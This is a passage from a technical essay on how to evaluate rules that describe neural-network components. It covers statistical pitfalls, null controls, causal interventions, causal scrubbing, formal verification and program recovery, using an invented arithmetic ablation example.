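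Such a test can miss overly broad descriptions. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.2% of inputs, and a description returns "yes" on exactly those inputs plus another 0.2%. Half of its "yes" predictions are wrong, but a sample of 25 random inputs includes one of these mistakes only about 5% of the time, so the description looks perfect in most tests. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this helps explain why GPT-4's neuron explanations originally scored high.

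Generated inputs can cause the opposite bias. If a language model writes ten sentences about dogs and the researcher labels only those ten as containing dogs, any dogs in the other test sentences go unlabelled. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, such evaluations favour descriptions that are too specific.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, chose their negative examples more carefully but still ran into the problem of proportions. They studied 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens from its vocabulary, and looked for features that respond to the first letter of a token. For each letter, they chose the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. They then showed a language model 30 tokens that activated a feature and 30 that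 didn't, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. The inactive tokens matched the active ones in length, frequency and whether they were English words, so a rule couldn't score well just by describing short or common words.

The test samples contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, and Zhang and colleagues note that this favours broad rules. On a sample with equal groups, "contains the letter" scored 0.78, the language model's rules scored 0.73 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. On the whole test vocabulary, all of these descriptions had an F1 between 0.55 and 0.65. A rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. That feature was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such features respond roughly to a letter near the start of a token.

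Matching the negatives prevents a rule from exploiting superficial differences, while keeping the natural proportions ensures that its score fully reflects its false positives. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring explanations on the whole vocabulary, which is easy with single tokens. Nobody can list every possible prompt, but an arithmetic study can use all prompts within a range of operands, or a random sample of them.

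### Small samples

Suppose the researcher tests a rule on 200 held-out prompts, of which ten flip, and the rule has two false positives. Its MCC is 0.66 if it correctly predicts six of the flips and 0.72 if it correctly predicts seven, so a difference of one prompt can change whether the rule meets a cutoff of 0.70.

The number of flips also depends partly on chance. With a true prevalence of 5%, 200 random prompts contain 10 flips on average but could easily contain 5 or 16. With a prevalence of 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that the 200 prompts contain no flips, in which case the MCC is undefined.

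A confidence interval makes this uncertainty visible. Itaya and colleagues derive two kinds from the four counts. Both start with a standard error s, which they calculate by working out how much the MCC moves when each of the four proportions changes slightly. The first interval is simply

MCC ± 1.96 × s

For the rule that found seven flips, s is 0.117 and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.95. It is symmetric, although an MCC can't exceed 1 and its estimates tend to spread further down than up when the true value is high. The second method allows for this by first stretching the scale with Fisher's z transformation:

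z = ½ × ln((1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC))

The standard error on the new scale is s / (1 − MCC²). The researcher computes the interval on that scale and converts both ends back to MCC, which gives 0.41 to 0.89. The researcher therefore can't tell from the 200 prompts whether the rule is mediocre or excellent.

On the full 10,000 prompts, the example's score of 0.75 has an interval from 0.72 to 0.78, entirely above the cutoff. By the same calculation, the researcher would need about 3,400 prompts, including about 170 flips, to keep the lower end above 0.70.

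Itaya and colleagues checked their intervals by simulating a million samples for each of many settings. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. These are the results for a true MCC of 0.8 and a prevalence of 10%:

| Inputs per sample | Simple interval | Fisher's z | Fisher's z with textbook error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.8% | 94.1% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 90.6% | 96.0% | 57.5% |
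| 500 | 94.1% | 95.1% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 57.8% |

The last column uses the textbook standard error for correlations, 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of inputs. This formula is valid for normally distributed variables, but the MCC correlates two yes-or-no variables, and in this setting the formula is still wrong with 10,000 inputs. Software that treats an MCC as an ordinary correlation may therefore report intervals that are much too narrow.

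The table omits samples where no interval could be computed. With 50 inputs, this happened in about 11% of samples for Fisher's z, mostly because the rule scored exactly 1 even though its true MCC was 0.8. So a perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulations also stop at a prevalence of 10%, so they provide little evidence about how the intervals perform when flips are much rarer.

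The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. The researcher draws 200 prompts at random from the 200 test prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the MCC. After several thousand such resamples, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The model doesn't have to be run again, because the flips are already recorded. But resampling adds no new information, so if the test set contains only three flips, every resample can draw only on those three.

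A researcher comparing two rules should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. Both rules face the same prompts, so they often make errors on the same ones, and separate intervals for each score don't account for this overlap. Itaya and colleagues apply this method to published results on programs that recognise enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. The test set had 200 enhancers and 200 other sequences. The developers of a new program had reported promising performance compared with earlier ones, including EnhancerPred. Itaya and colleagues didn't know how often the new program and EnhancerPred made the same mistakes, so they tried the full range of possibilities. The difference in MCC wasn't statistically significant in any of these cases.

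### Searching for the highest score

Confidence intervals are valid only if the researcher chose the rule before looking at the test data. If the researcher tries many rules on that data and reports the best one, luck raises its score.

In a set of 200 prompts with ten flips, a candidate rule that returns yes on ten prompts at random usually catches one flip or none, and its MCC is zero on average. Among 10,000 such rules, however, the best almost always catches at least four flips, for an MCC of 0.37, and about one time in five it catches five or more, for an MCC of at least 0.47. If the researcher repeats the search for 1,000 components whose flips are equally random, the best of the ten million rule-component pairs will almost certainly reach an MCC of 0.58.

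A search can easily involve more than 10,000 candidate rules. With 100 predicates, there are about 1.3 million ways to combine three of them with AND, counting negations. Many of these rules overlap, so they offer fewer independent chances of a high score than 1.3 million separate rules would, but the search is still large. Larger samples make high scores by luck much less likely. With 10,000 prompts and 500 flips, the best of 10,000 random rules would score only about 0.04.

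*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance threshold by chance. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

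For rules, held-out data is usually the more practical remedy. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a language model produced a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% of the features passed a test on new tokens, so most of the rules described little beyond the examples the model had been given.

Held-out data no longer protects against luck once the researcher uses it to choose among rules. If 500 rules survive the first stage and the researcher reports the one with the highest held-out MCC, that score is inflated too. The researcher then needs a third set of prompts, used only once, for the final score. The same applies if a researcher tests one rule for each of 300 components and describes only the best five.

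Near-duplicate prompts can also make a held-out score misleading. Suppose a channel matters only for prompts whose first operand is 15, 35 or 45, and the researcher splits the prompts at random. Each of these operands then appears in both halves, with different second operands. A rule that lists the three numbers will pass the held-out test, which is the right result if the claim is only about those operands. But the much more general rule "the first operand ends in 5" may pass almost as well if the prompts contain few other first operands ending in 5.

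To test the general claim, the researcher can hold out whole operands, for example by fitting the rule to first operands below 50 and testing it on those from 50 to 99. For jailbreaks, the researcher can similarly keep all rewordings of a prompt on the same side of the split. Duplicates also make a sample look larger than it is. If 200 prompts consist of 20 templates with ten rewordings each, and all rewordings of a template behave alike, the test contains only 20 independent cases. The true standard error is about three times the one calculated by treating all 200 prompts as independent. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole templates instead of single prompts.

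### Null controls

A null control repeats the search procedure in a setting where no real relation should exist. It shows how high a score the search can produce without one, and the researcher does not need to count how many independent rules the search tried.

The simplest version shuffles the target. In the invented example, the researcher reassigns the 500 "flipped" labels to random prompts, runs the rule search again and records the final MCC. After many repetitions, the researcher compares the real score with the shuffled ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

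p = (1 + number of control runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of control runs)

If three of 100 shuffled runs match the real score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number of runs, but the number of runs limits how small p can be. The smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 runs and 0.0099 with 100.

The control must repeat every step that used the target. MechaRule, the procedure from Sovrano and colleagues, has several such steps. It first extracts a rule about the model's behaviour, then uses that rule to guide the search for components, and finally fits rules to the flips of the components it finds. A control that shuffled the flips only before the final fit would not account for any advantage from the earlier selection. The order of the steps may also favour components that suit a rule, so the share of shortlisted components with good rules may not hold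 for the whole network.

Even a weak rule can beat shuffled targets. With 10,000 prompts, random rules rarely exceed an MCC of 0.04, so a rule with an MCC of 0.10 would pass easily. A rule can also pass because it describes prompts on which the model is nearly undecided, since ablating almost any channel may flip the model's output on those prompts.

To test whether a rule is specific to its channel, the researcher can score it against the flips of other channels, say 20 random ones in the same layer with similar flip rates. If the rule scores 0.75 on its own channel and about 0.05 on the others, it describes something specific to that channel. If it scores 0.60 on the others, it mostly describes prompts that break easily. The flip rates need to be similar because otherwise differences in flip rate alone could explain a gap in scores.

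Zhang and colleagues used a control of this kind to test whether one feature describes a broader category than another. For example, a feature for news media is broader than features that respond to Reuters and CNN. They wrote a rule for each feature and checked on held-out tokens whether the broader rule accepted the narrower feature's tokens and the narrower rule rejected the rest. Of the 40 pairs whose broader feature was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% passed. None passed when they replaced the broader feature with an unrelated one of the same size. The gap is large enough that the number of pairs hardly matters, and the control rules out the possibility that any feature of that size would have passed.

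A third control tests whether the result depends on training. The researcher applies the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They found features that looked interpretable in the random networks too, and the automated scores did not distinguish those networks from trained ones. A high score for a feature's description therefore can't show by itself that the feature reflects something the model learned.

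*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes three experiments that show how much the choice of comparison matters. In the first, researchers used 1,000 sentences to train probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an early transformer. Probes on every layer clearly beat random guessing. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

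In the second experiment, which used probes to detect parts of speech, the middle layers did beat the random copies, but the other layers didn't. Those other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because the comparison measures only what training adds. A word's vector already contains a lot of information about its part of speech before the first layer, and much of that survives a pass through random layers.

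In the third experiment, the researchers kept the trained word vectors of a small language model, Pythia-160m, and randomized only the layers above them. They then used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probes explained about 45% of the variation using the word vectors alone, and about 38% using the last randomized layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors, and at the last layer the gap between the trained and randomized networks was far larger than chance would explain. So the trained model's layers do add spatial information, but most of it is already in the word vectors.

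These results apply most directly to rules about activity. A channel in a random network might well respond to first operands ending in 5 only because the tokens for those numbers have something in common. A rule describing this response would be true of the channel's activity, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned a step of arithmetic.

Flips need a different control, because a network with random weights would answer almost no addition prompts correctly, leaving hardly any eligible inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists milder controls, such as reinitializing a single block of the network, applying a random rotation to a layer's activations or using a partly trained version of the model. A rotation suits ablation well. The researcher leaves the model intact but ablates a random direction in the layer, which mixes many channels, then searches for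 a rule about the resulting flips. If random directions yield rules as good as those for single channels, the channels are not special units of the computation.

Causal methods still need such controls. The same paper cites work in which circuit discovery and other intervention-based methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. It also argues that a null control is only a minimum, since it can rule out chance but can't distinguish between two explanations that fit equally well.

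### Outside the fitted distribution

Two rules can agree on every test prompt and still disagree on others. If both operands in the test prompts have at most two digits, their sum never exceeds 198, so "the result is at least 90" and "the result is between 90 and 198" always give the same answer and get the same score. On "105 + 340 =", the first rule returns yes and the second returns no.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how simplified descriptions of a network perform on unfamiliar inputs. They trained transformers on tasks where they could control how new inputs differed from familiar ones, including processing strings of correctly matched brackets and completing computer code. They simplified the models' internal states, for example by keeping only a few dimensions or grouping similar states into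 clusters, and compared the simplified versions with the originals.

The simplified versions matched the models better on familiar kinds of input than on new ones that called for systematic generalization. Sometimes the model handled the new inputs correctly and its simplified version didn't, and sometimes the simplified version generalized better than the model. Friedman and colleagues count both as failures of faithfulness, because the simplified version no longer describes the model.

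A short rule simplifies a component much more drastically than these methods do, so there is at least as much reason to test it on new inputs. Readable rules are also particularly at risk of generalizing better than the components they describe. "The first operand ends in 5" applies to 105 and 2,345 as well as to 35, and readers will tend to assume that the channel generalizes in the same way. But the model may split longer numbers into several tokens, and the channel may respond only to numbers that fit into one. The rule would then be wrong about the channel for longer numbers that end in 5.

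The kind of new input matters as well. Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on images from nine classes and left out a tenth, a fish called the tench. Combinations of features learned from the other classes could still partly detect tench. They also tested artificial points that don't resemble real data, and warn against treating the two tests as interchangeable. For the arithmetic rule, a test on random strings of digits would be a poor substitute for a test on three-digit addition.

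For such a test, the researcher has to ablate the channel again on prompts from the new range, using the same replacement value, and count the flips. If the researcher instead recalculates the average activation over three-digit prompts, both the intervention and the inputs change, and either could cause a drop in the score. The flip rate will probably differ in the new range, so recall and the false-positive rate are a better basis for comparison than the MCC alone. If recall falls from 0.84 to 0.30 while the false-positive rate stays near 1.9%, the rule misses most of the flips in the new range, and the claim should be limited to the range in which the rule worked.

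## Putting the rule in place of the component

A rule that predicted every flip in the invented example would have an MCC of 1, but it still wouldn't show what the channel contributes to an answer. A flip means only that the model got the prompt wrong. If the model answers "35 + 62 =" with 87 after the ablation, it has probably lost something about the tens digit, and if it answers 92, something about the last digit. The rule is equally right in both cases. To test a description of what the channel does, a researcher has to replace the channel with the description and check whether the model still behaves the same way.

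### The rule as a switch

The simplest substitution uses the rule to switch the channel on and off. The researcher leaves the channel active on the 600 prompts where the rule returns yes and ablates it on the other 9,400. The model then gets 80 prompts wrong, which are the 80 flips that the rule misses. In the opposite test, the researcher ablates the channel only on the 600 prompts. This changes 420 answers, so the other 180 answers didn't depend on the channel even though the rule returned yes.

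A useless rule can easily pass either test on its own:

| Rule | Errors with the channel active only on "yes" prompts | Answers changed by ablating it only on "yes" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule from the example | 80 | 420 of 600 |
| Always yes | 0 | 500 of 10,000 |
| Yes on a single prompt that flips | 499 | 1 of 1 |

The first test detects missed flips but not false positives, so a rule that never switches the channel off gets a perfect result. The second test does the reverse, so a rule that covers only one well-chosen prompt also gets a perfect result.

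The number of errors also needs a baseline. With 80 errors, the model is right on 99.2% of the prompts, but it would be right on 95% even with the channel ablated everywhere. The rule therefore preserves 420 of the 500 answers that ablation would make wrong. That 84% is the rule's recall, and its precision is 420 out of 600. For one channel on prompts that the researcher has already run, the switch gives no information beyond the four counts.

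Putting rules in place of components does add information when the researcher switches several channels at once. Suppose, as before, that a second channel can replace the first on another 300 prompts, and that each channel has a rule that perfectly predicts which prompts flip when that channel alone is ablated. Ablating either channel alone flips none of the 300 prompts, so neither rule covers them. When both rules act as switches, both channels are off on those prompts and the model gets all 300 wrong.

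A switch lets the real activation through whenever the rule returns yes. In a stricter test, the researcher replaces the real activation with one fixed value when the rule returns yes and another when it returns no, such as the average activation in each group. Suppose 120 of the 600 answers become wrong. The switch caused no errors on these prompts, so on those 120 the model must use some detail of the activation that a plain "yes" leaves out, perhaps how far the result is above 90.

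### Interchange interventions

A researcher who knows what information a component carries should be able to change that information and predict the new answer. An interchange intervention does this by copying a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Huang, Geiger and colleagues did this with neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network first stores x + y at a location L and then adds z.

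They run the network on (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, but give L the state that it has on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should now add 4 + 5 from the second input to 3 from the first and answer 12. Other hypotheses about L predict other answers:

| What L holds | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|
| x + y | 12 |
| x only | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

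Ablating L would probably disturb the answer in each of the first three cases, so ablation could not distinguish them. The choice of inputs matters too. If the second input were (4, 2, 6), the first two rows would both give 9, because y would be 2 in both inputs.

Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs a and a′:

algorithm(a, with x + y taken from a′) = network(a, with L taken from a′)

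With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the equation holds for every pair, and a similar one holds for the location that stores z, then every intervention on the algorithm has an equivalent in the network, and the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share that match, called interchange intervention accuracy.

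In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained several quantifiers and negations, as in "every baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped algorithm had produced the correct labels by combining words into phrases. A fine-tuned BERT got 88.5% of the test cases right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. In the interchange tests, BERT followed part of the tree, but the LSTM showed no such structure.

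Later work extended the method. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) covers variables spread over many neurons. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the test as a training objective, so that a network learns to respond to exchanges as a chosen algorithm would. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that exchanges may suit neural networks better than other interventions because they use only values that the model produces.

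Researchers can't run the full test on a rule about flips, because it predicts that an answer will be wrong but not which wrong answer the model will give. They would first have to add to the rule what the channel passes to later layers, for instance "the last digit of the first operand is 5", and how those layers use it.

### Causal scrubbing

Even without that addition, the rule divides the prompts into two groups, and a researcher can test whether the channel treats the prompts within each group alike. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses this principle. The researcher hypothesizes which properties of an input a component responds to, then replaces the component's activation with one from a random input that has the same properties. If the hypothesis is correct, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

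For "35 + 62 =", the replacement could come from "45 + 51 =", where the rule also returns yes, but not from "12 + 31 =". Suppose these replacements cause 150 errors over the 10,000 prompts, compared with 520 when the replacement can come from any prompt. The rule's two groups then account for (520 − 150) / 520, or 71%, of the errors. The remaining 150 errors mean the channel carries some information that the model uses but the rule leaves out.

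A good result is weaker evidence for a hypothesis that sorts the prompts into many groups. "Always yes" puts all prompts into one group and would cause about 520 errors. A hypothesis that gave every prompt its own group would cause none, because each prompt would get its own activation back. A long rule with many exceptions can move towards one group per prompt if the researcher treats every clause as a separate group, and it then passes without explaining much.

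### Checking the steps in between

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that causal abstraction and causal scrubbing compare outputs but tend not to compare internal states directly. A multi-step explanation could therefore produce the right output through steps the network doesn't take. They propose four conditions, which they call axioms.

The conditions need a translation in each direction between activations and symbols. An abstraction function turns activations into symbols, for example by reading any activation above 0.5 as "yes". A concretization function turns symbols back into activations that the rest of the network can process.

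| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The explanation from the start through step i | The network's state after step i, in symbols |
| 2. Component equivalence | Step i of the explanation, starting from the network's own state in symbols | The network's state after step i, in symbols |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The explanation through step i, then the rest of the network | The network's normal output |
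| 4. Component replaceability | The network with only step i replaced | The network's normal output |

Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. Testing steps separately isn't enough because their errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 2% of inputs, the complete explanation has a wrong step on 20% of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer they trained on 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as (x₀ OR x₁) AND (x₁ OR NOT x₂), and the task is to say whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

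Their explanation has three steps. The first layer of the transformer parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 MLP neurons check the formula against the 32 possible assignments of true and false, with each neuron covering a few of them. The rest of the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 is active.

They wrote two sets of rules for the 34 neurons. The simple rules state that a neuron is active if at least one assignment from its list makes the formula true. The other set consists of decision trees, which can also express that some assignments make a neuron less active. These are the values of ε, each the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

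| Test | Decision trees | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the state of the neurons | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Replacing the neurons | 1.28% | 0.29% |

A predicted state counts as correct only if the predictions for all 34 neurons are right. If the neurons' errors were independent, an error rate of only 1.1% for each rule would be enough to make the predicted state wrong on 30.9% of formulas.

The simple rules predict the neurons less accurately but work better as replacements for them, probably because checking all 32 assignments is a correct way to solve 2-SAT. If the simple rules together cover every assignment, their output is always correct and differs from the model's only on the 0.24% of formulas that the model gets wrong. A substitution test that compares only outputs can therefore favour rules that solve the task over rules that accurately describe the neurons.

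The result also depended on how the rule's output was converted back into an activation. When a rule returned yes, Palumbo and colleagues set the neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 cut-off for an active neuron. Without this amplification, the substitution changed up to 24.9% of outputs with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple rules. A rule can fail a substitution test because of the value written into the network, just as a flip rate depends on the replacement value.

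For the first layer, the state matched on all 80,000 test formulas when "x₀ OR x₁" and "x₁ OR x₀" counted as the same clause. When order mattered, ε was 84.9%. Replacing the layer with the rule still changed up to 4.2% of outputs, because the real activations contain details that a list of clauses omits.

The result can depend entirely on how finely the researcher compares states. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched the network on every test input when they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal, but on practically none when they instead rounded the states at one step to one decimal place.

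### Incompatible explanations that pass

A more basic objection is that more than one explanation may pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Several algorithms compute XOR, including "(p OR q) AND NOT (p AND q)" and "(p AND NOT q) OR (q AND NOT p)". They give the same answers but compute different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 ways of reading its neurons as logic gates. They also used interchange interventions to look for places where the network might implement two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect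 placements, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one valid placement. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but there was no clear further drop beyond four functions.

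Méloux and colleagues also found many valid circuits in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, including 3,209 in the last few layers alone. The problem may still be specific to toy tasks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs on which explanations could differ, while an arithmetic task has thousands. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different but argue that someone needs to show why the problem would disappear.

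They discuss several ways to respond. One is to give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predict or control the network. This works well for a rule about flips, which is no less useful if a second rule predicts equally well, but not for the claim that a channel computes a particular property. Choosing the simplest explanation helps little, because more than one explanation still remained in their experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. A stronger requirement is that an explanation account for the components it leaves out and show causally that they don't matter.

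Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, identify a further source of freedom in the alignment map, a reversible function that recodes a layer's activations. Researchers use it because information often isn't stored in single neurons. They exchange part of the recoded vector between inputs, then reverse the recoding. They train the map so that these exchanges give the answers the algorithm predicts.

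Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers
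- the network solves the task

Roughly, an exchange creates a combination of recoded values that no single input produces. An unrestricted map can send that combination to whatever state makes the network give the desired answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice, even when the last assumption is false. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the IOI task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm recorded the order in which two names appeared. With a neural network as the alignment map, interchange accuracy was 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

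The obvious reply is to limit the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose during training much as the model's own performance did. An informative test should give results like these. However, the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they encode some concepts nonlinearly. So a failed test could mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the map was too simple.

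Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off and never fully settled it. Some reported accuracy with a measure of the probe's complexity, and others checked how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels. Alignment maps need similar controls, and Sutter and colleagues' result makes a comparison with an untrained network especially important. They note that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Still, they measured the accuracies above on held-out inputs, so testing on held-out data alone doesn't solve the problem.

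A rule about one MLP output channel leaves less room for this because there is no map to train. Researchers still choose the predicates and search through channels and rules, and null controls can test the effect of that freedom.

### What exact checks cover

All these tests use samples of inputs. For small enough problems, a program called a solver can either find an input on which a rule and a circuit disagree or prove that none exists. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a solver on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters for two tasks, closing a quotation with the right mark and closing a bracket with the right type.

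Each task had 128 possible inputs. The solver proved that each circuit agreed with a short program on all of them and gave the same answer when only irrelevant parts of the input changed. It also proved that every connection in the circuit mattered for at least one input, and that small changes to the final internal state never altered the decision. Running all 128 inputs would be enough to show that a circuit agrees with its program, but the result about small changes needs a proof because there are infinitely many of them.

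Somani proved the same four properties for quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2 small, on 1,280 listed prompts. The guarantee applies to a model that he had modified for the purpose by removing its normalization steps, replacing an attention head with a symbolic program and adjusting the program's output weights. The verified circuit has only three connections. Somani states that the proof doesn't show that the original attention head followed the program. The solver also found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts.

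He built the circuit because the ones he had found in the unmodified network kept falling just short of perfect accuracy. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Another, selected on 512 prompts, was right on 255 of 256 new ones. In a third test, a bracket circuit got all 512 prompts right, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads.

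In a separate test, a proposed program for quotation marks matched a circuit on 100% of the examples used to fit it. The solver's exhaustive check then found a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, on which the two differed.

Somani's work also shows why a substitution needs an ablation for comparison. In one attempt, he replaced two attention heads with programs and retrained the whole model until all its decisions were right, but he could then remove both programs without changing any decision. The model had a backup from the start, since removing the two original heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct. Perfect behaviour after a substitution is therefore weak evidence for a rule if the model behaves almost as well with nothing in the component's place.

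### Recovering whole programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) try to replace an entire trained transformer with a readable program in RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. One selects positions in a sequence, another combines information from them, and a third transforms each position separately.

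The method first translates the transformer into an equivalent program. The translation is exact if the transformer's normalization steps can be made linear. The program can be enormous, and for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every part whose removal hardly affects the output, which reduced this program to three lines. Finally, it replaces the remaining learned operations with standard ones where possible. The resulting program counts how often each character occurs and outputs the one with the highest count.

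The models were small and trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens. Recovery counted as successful if the program matched the model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. Among algorithmic tasks such as copying and sorting, recovery succeeded for all eight on which a model handled inputs longer than those it was trained on, and for none of the other three. Among formal languages, such as strings of matched brackets, it succeeded for nine of the 14 on which models handled longer inputs.

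Replacing every step with a program gives much stronger evidence about a computation than a rule for one component does. But a 90% match is not proof, because the program may still be wrong on one input in ten. Failures to find a program are also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues see them mainly as a sign that a model has no simple program, but they acknowledge that the method can miss one, for example if the normalization steps can't be made linear.

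Programs are easier to verify than networks. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting, into a language that already has automatic checkers. A checker can then prove, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same strings, whatever their length. The general problem is undecidable, so no method can settle every such question, but their tool took at most 300 seconds to write and check each of their benchmark programs. The proof covers the program and not a trained network. If a researcher recovers a program that matches a network 90% of the time, proving something about the program does not make that match more reliable.

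### Networks with known answers

Another approach is to build the network from a program, so that the correct explanation is known in advance. The Tracr compiler converts a RASP program directly into transformer weights. The resulting transformers are artificial, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they use only hard attention, which selects a position completely or not at all, and often have more layers than they need.

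InterpBench pairs 86 programs with matching transformers, each trained to respond to interchange interventions as its program would. This training keeps the known circuit while producing weights more like those of an ordinary model. A second collection, TracrBench, has 121 programs written by GPT-4.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) use such networks to test localization. They trained a graph neural network on models with known circuits, then used it to find the circuits in 16 others. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it. The median score was 0.946, compared with 0.926 when they stopped the graph network from passing information between connections. An existing explanation method they adapted reached 0.950, so the new approach isn't clearly better.

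Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to these partly artificial networks, and they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer. Their score also measures only whether a method finds the right connections. Researchers could use the same networks to test rules, since the source program specifies what each part should compute. They could ablate one component, fit a rule to the flips without looking at the program, and then compare the rule with the program. If the rule had a high MCC but named a property that the program never uses, it would predict the flips without describing the computation.

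## How to report localization and rule quality

After ablating a channel and fitting a rule to its flips, a researcher has two results, a flip rate and a score for the rule. Either can be high when the other is low, so merging them into one finding, such as "this channel handles first operands ending in 5", hides how much evidence there is for each.

### Four combinations

Suppose a researcher ablates four channels on the same 10,000 eligible prompts and looks for the best rule for each. The numbers are invented:

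| Effect and rule | Flips | MCC | Claim that the results permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect, good rule | 4,000 | 0.90 | The model needs this channel for many answers, and the rule predicts which ones |
| Strong effect, poor rule | 4,000 | 0.15 | The model needs this channel for many answers, but no rule tried so far predicts which ones |
| Weak effect, good rule | 50 | 0.90 | The model needs this channel for a few answers, and the rule predicts which ones |
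| Weak effect, poor rule | 50 | 0.15 | The model needs this channel for a few answers, and no rule tried so far predicts which ones |

A strong effect is still a real causal finding even if the rule is poor. But it would be a mistake to label the channel with the best available rule, because a rule with an MCC of 0.15 gives little information about when the channel matters.

A channel with a weak effect and a good rule would rank low in a search for influential components, although it may be the easiest of the four to understand. If ablating a channel flips no answers, a good rule can only be about another target, such as the channel's activity. The researcher could then write that the channel is active when the first operand ends in 5 and that ablating it alone changed no answers. The ablation result doesn't show that the channel is irrelevant, because an ablation can have no effect when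 the model spreads the information over many components (Lin and Liu, 2026, *Position*).

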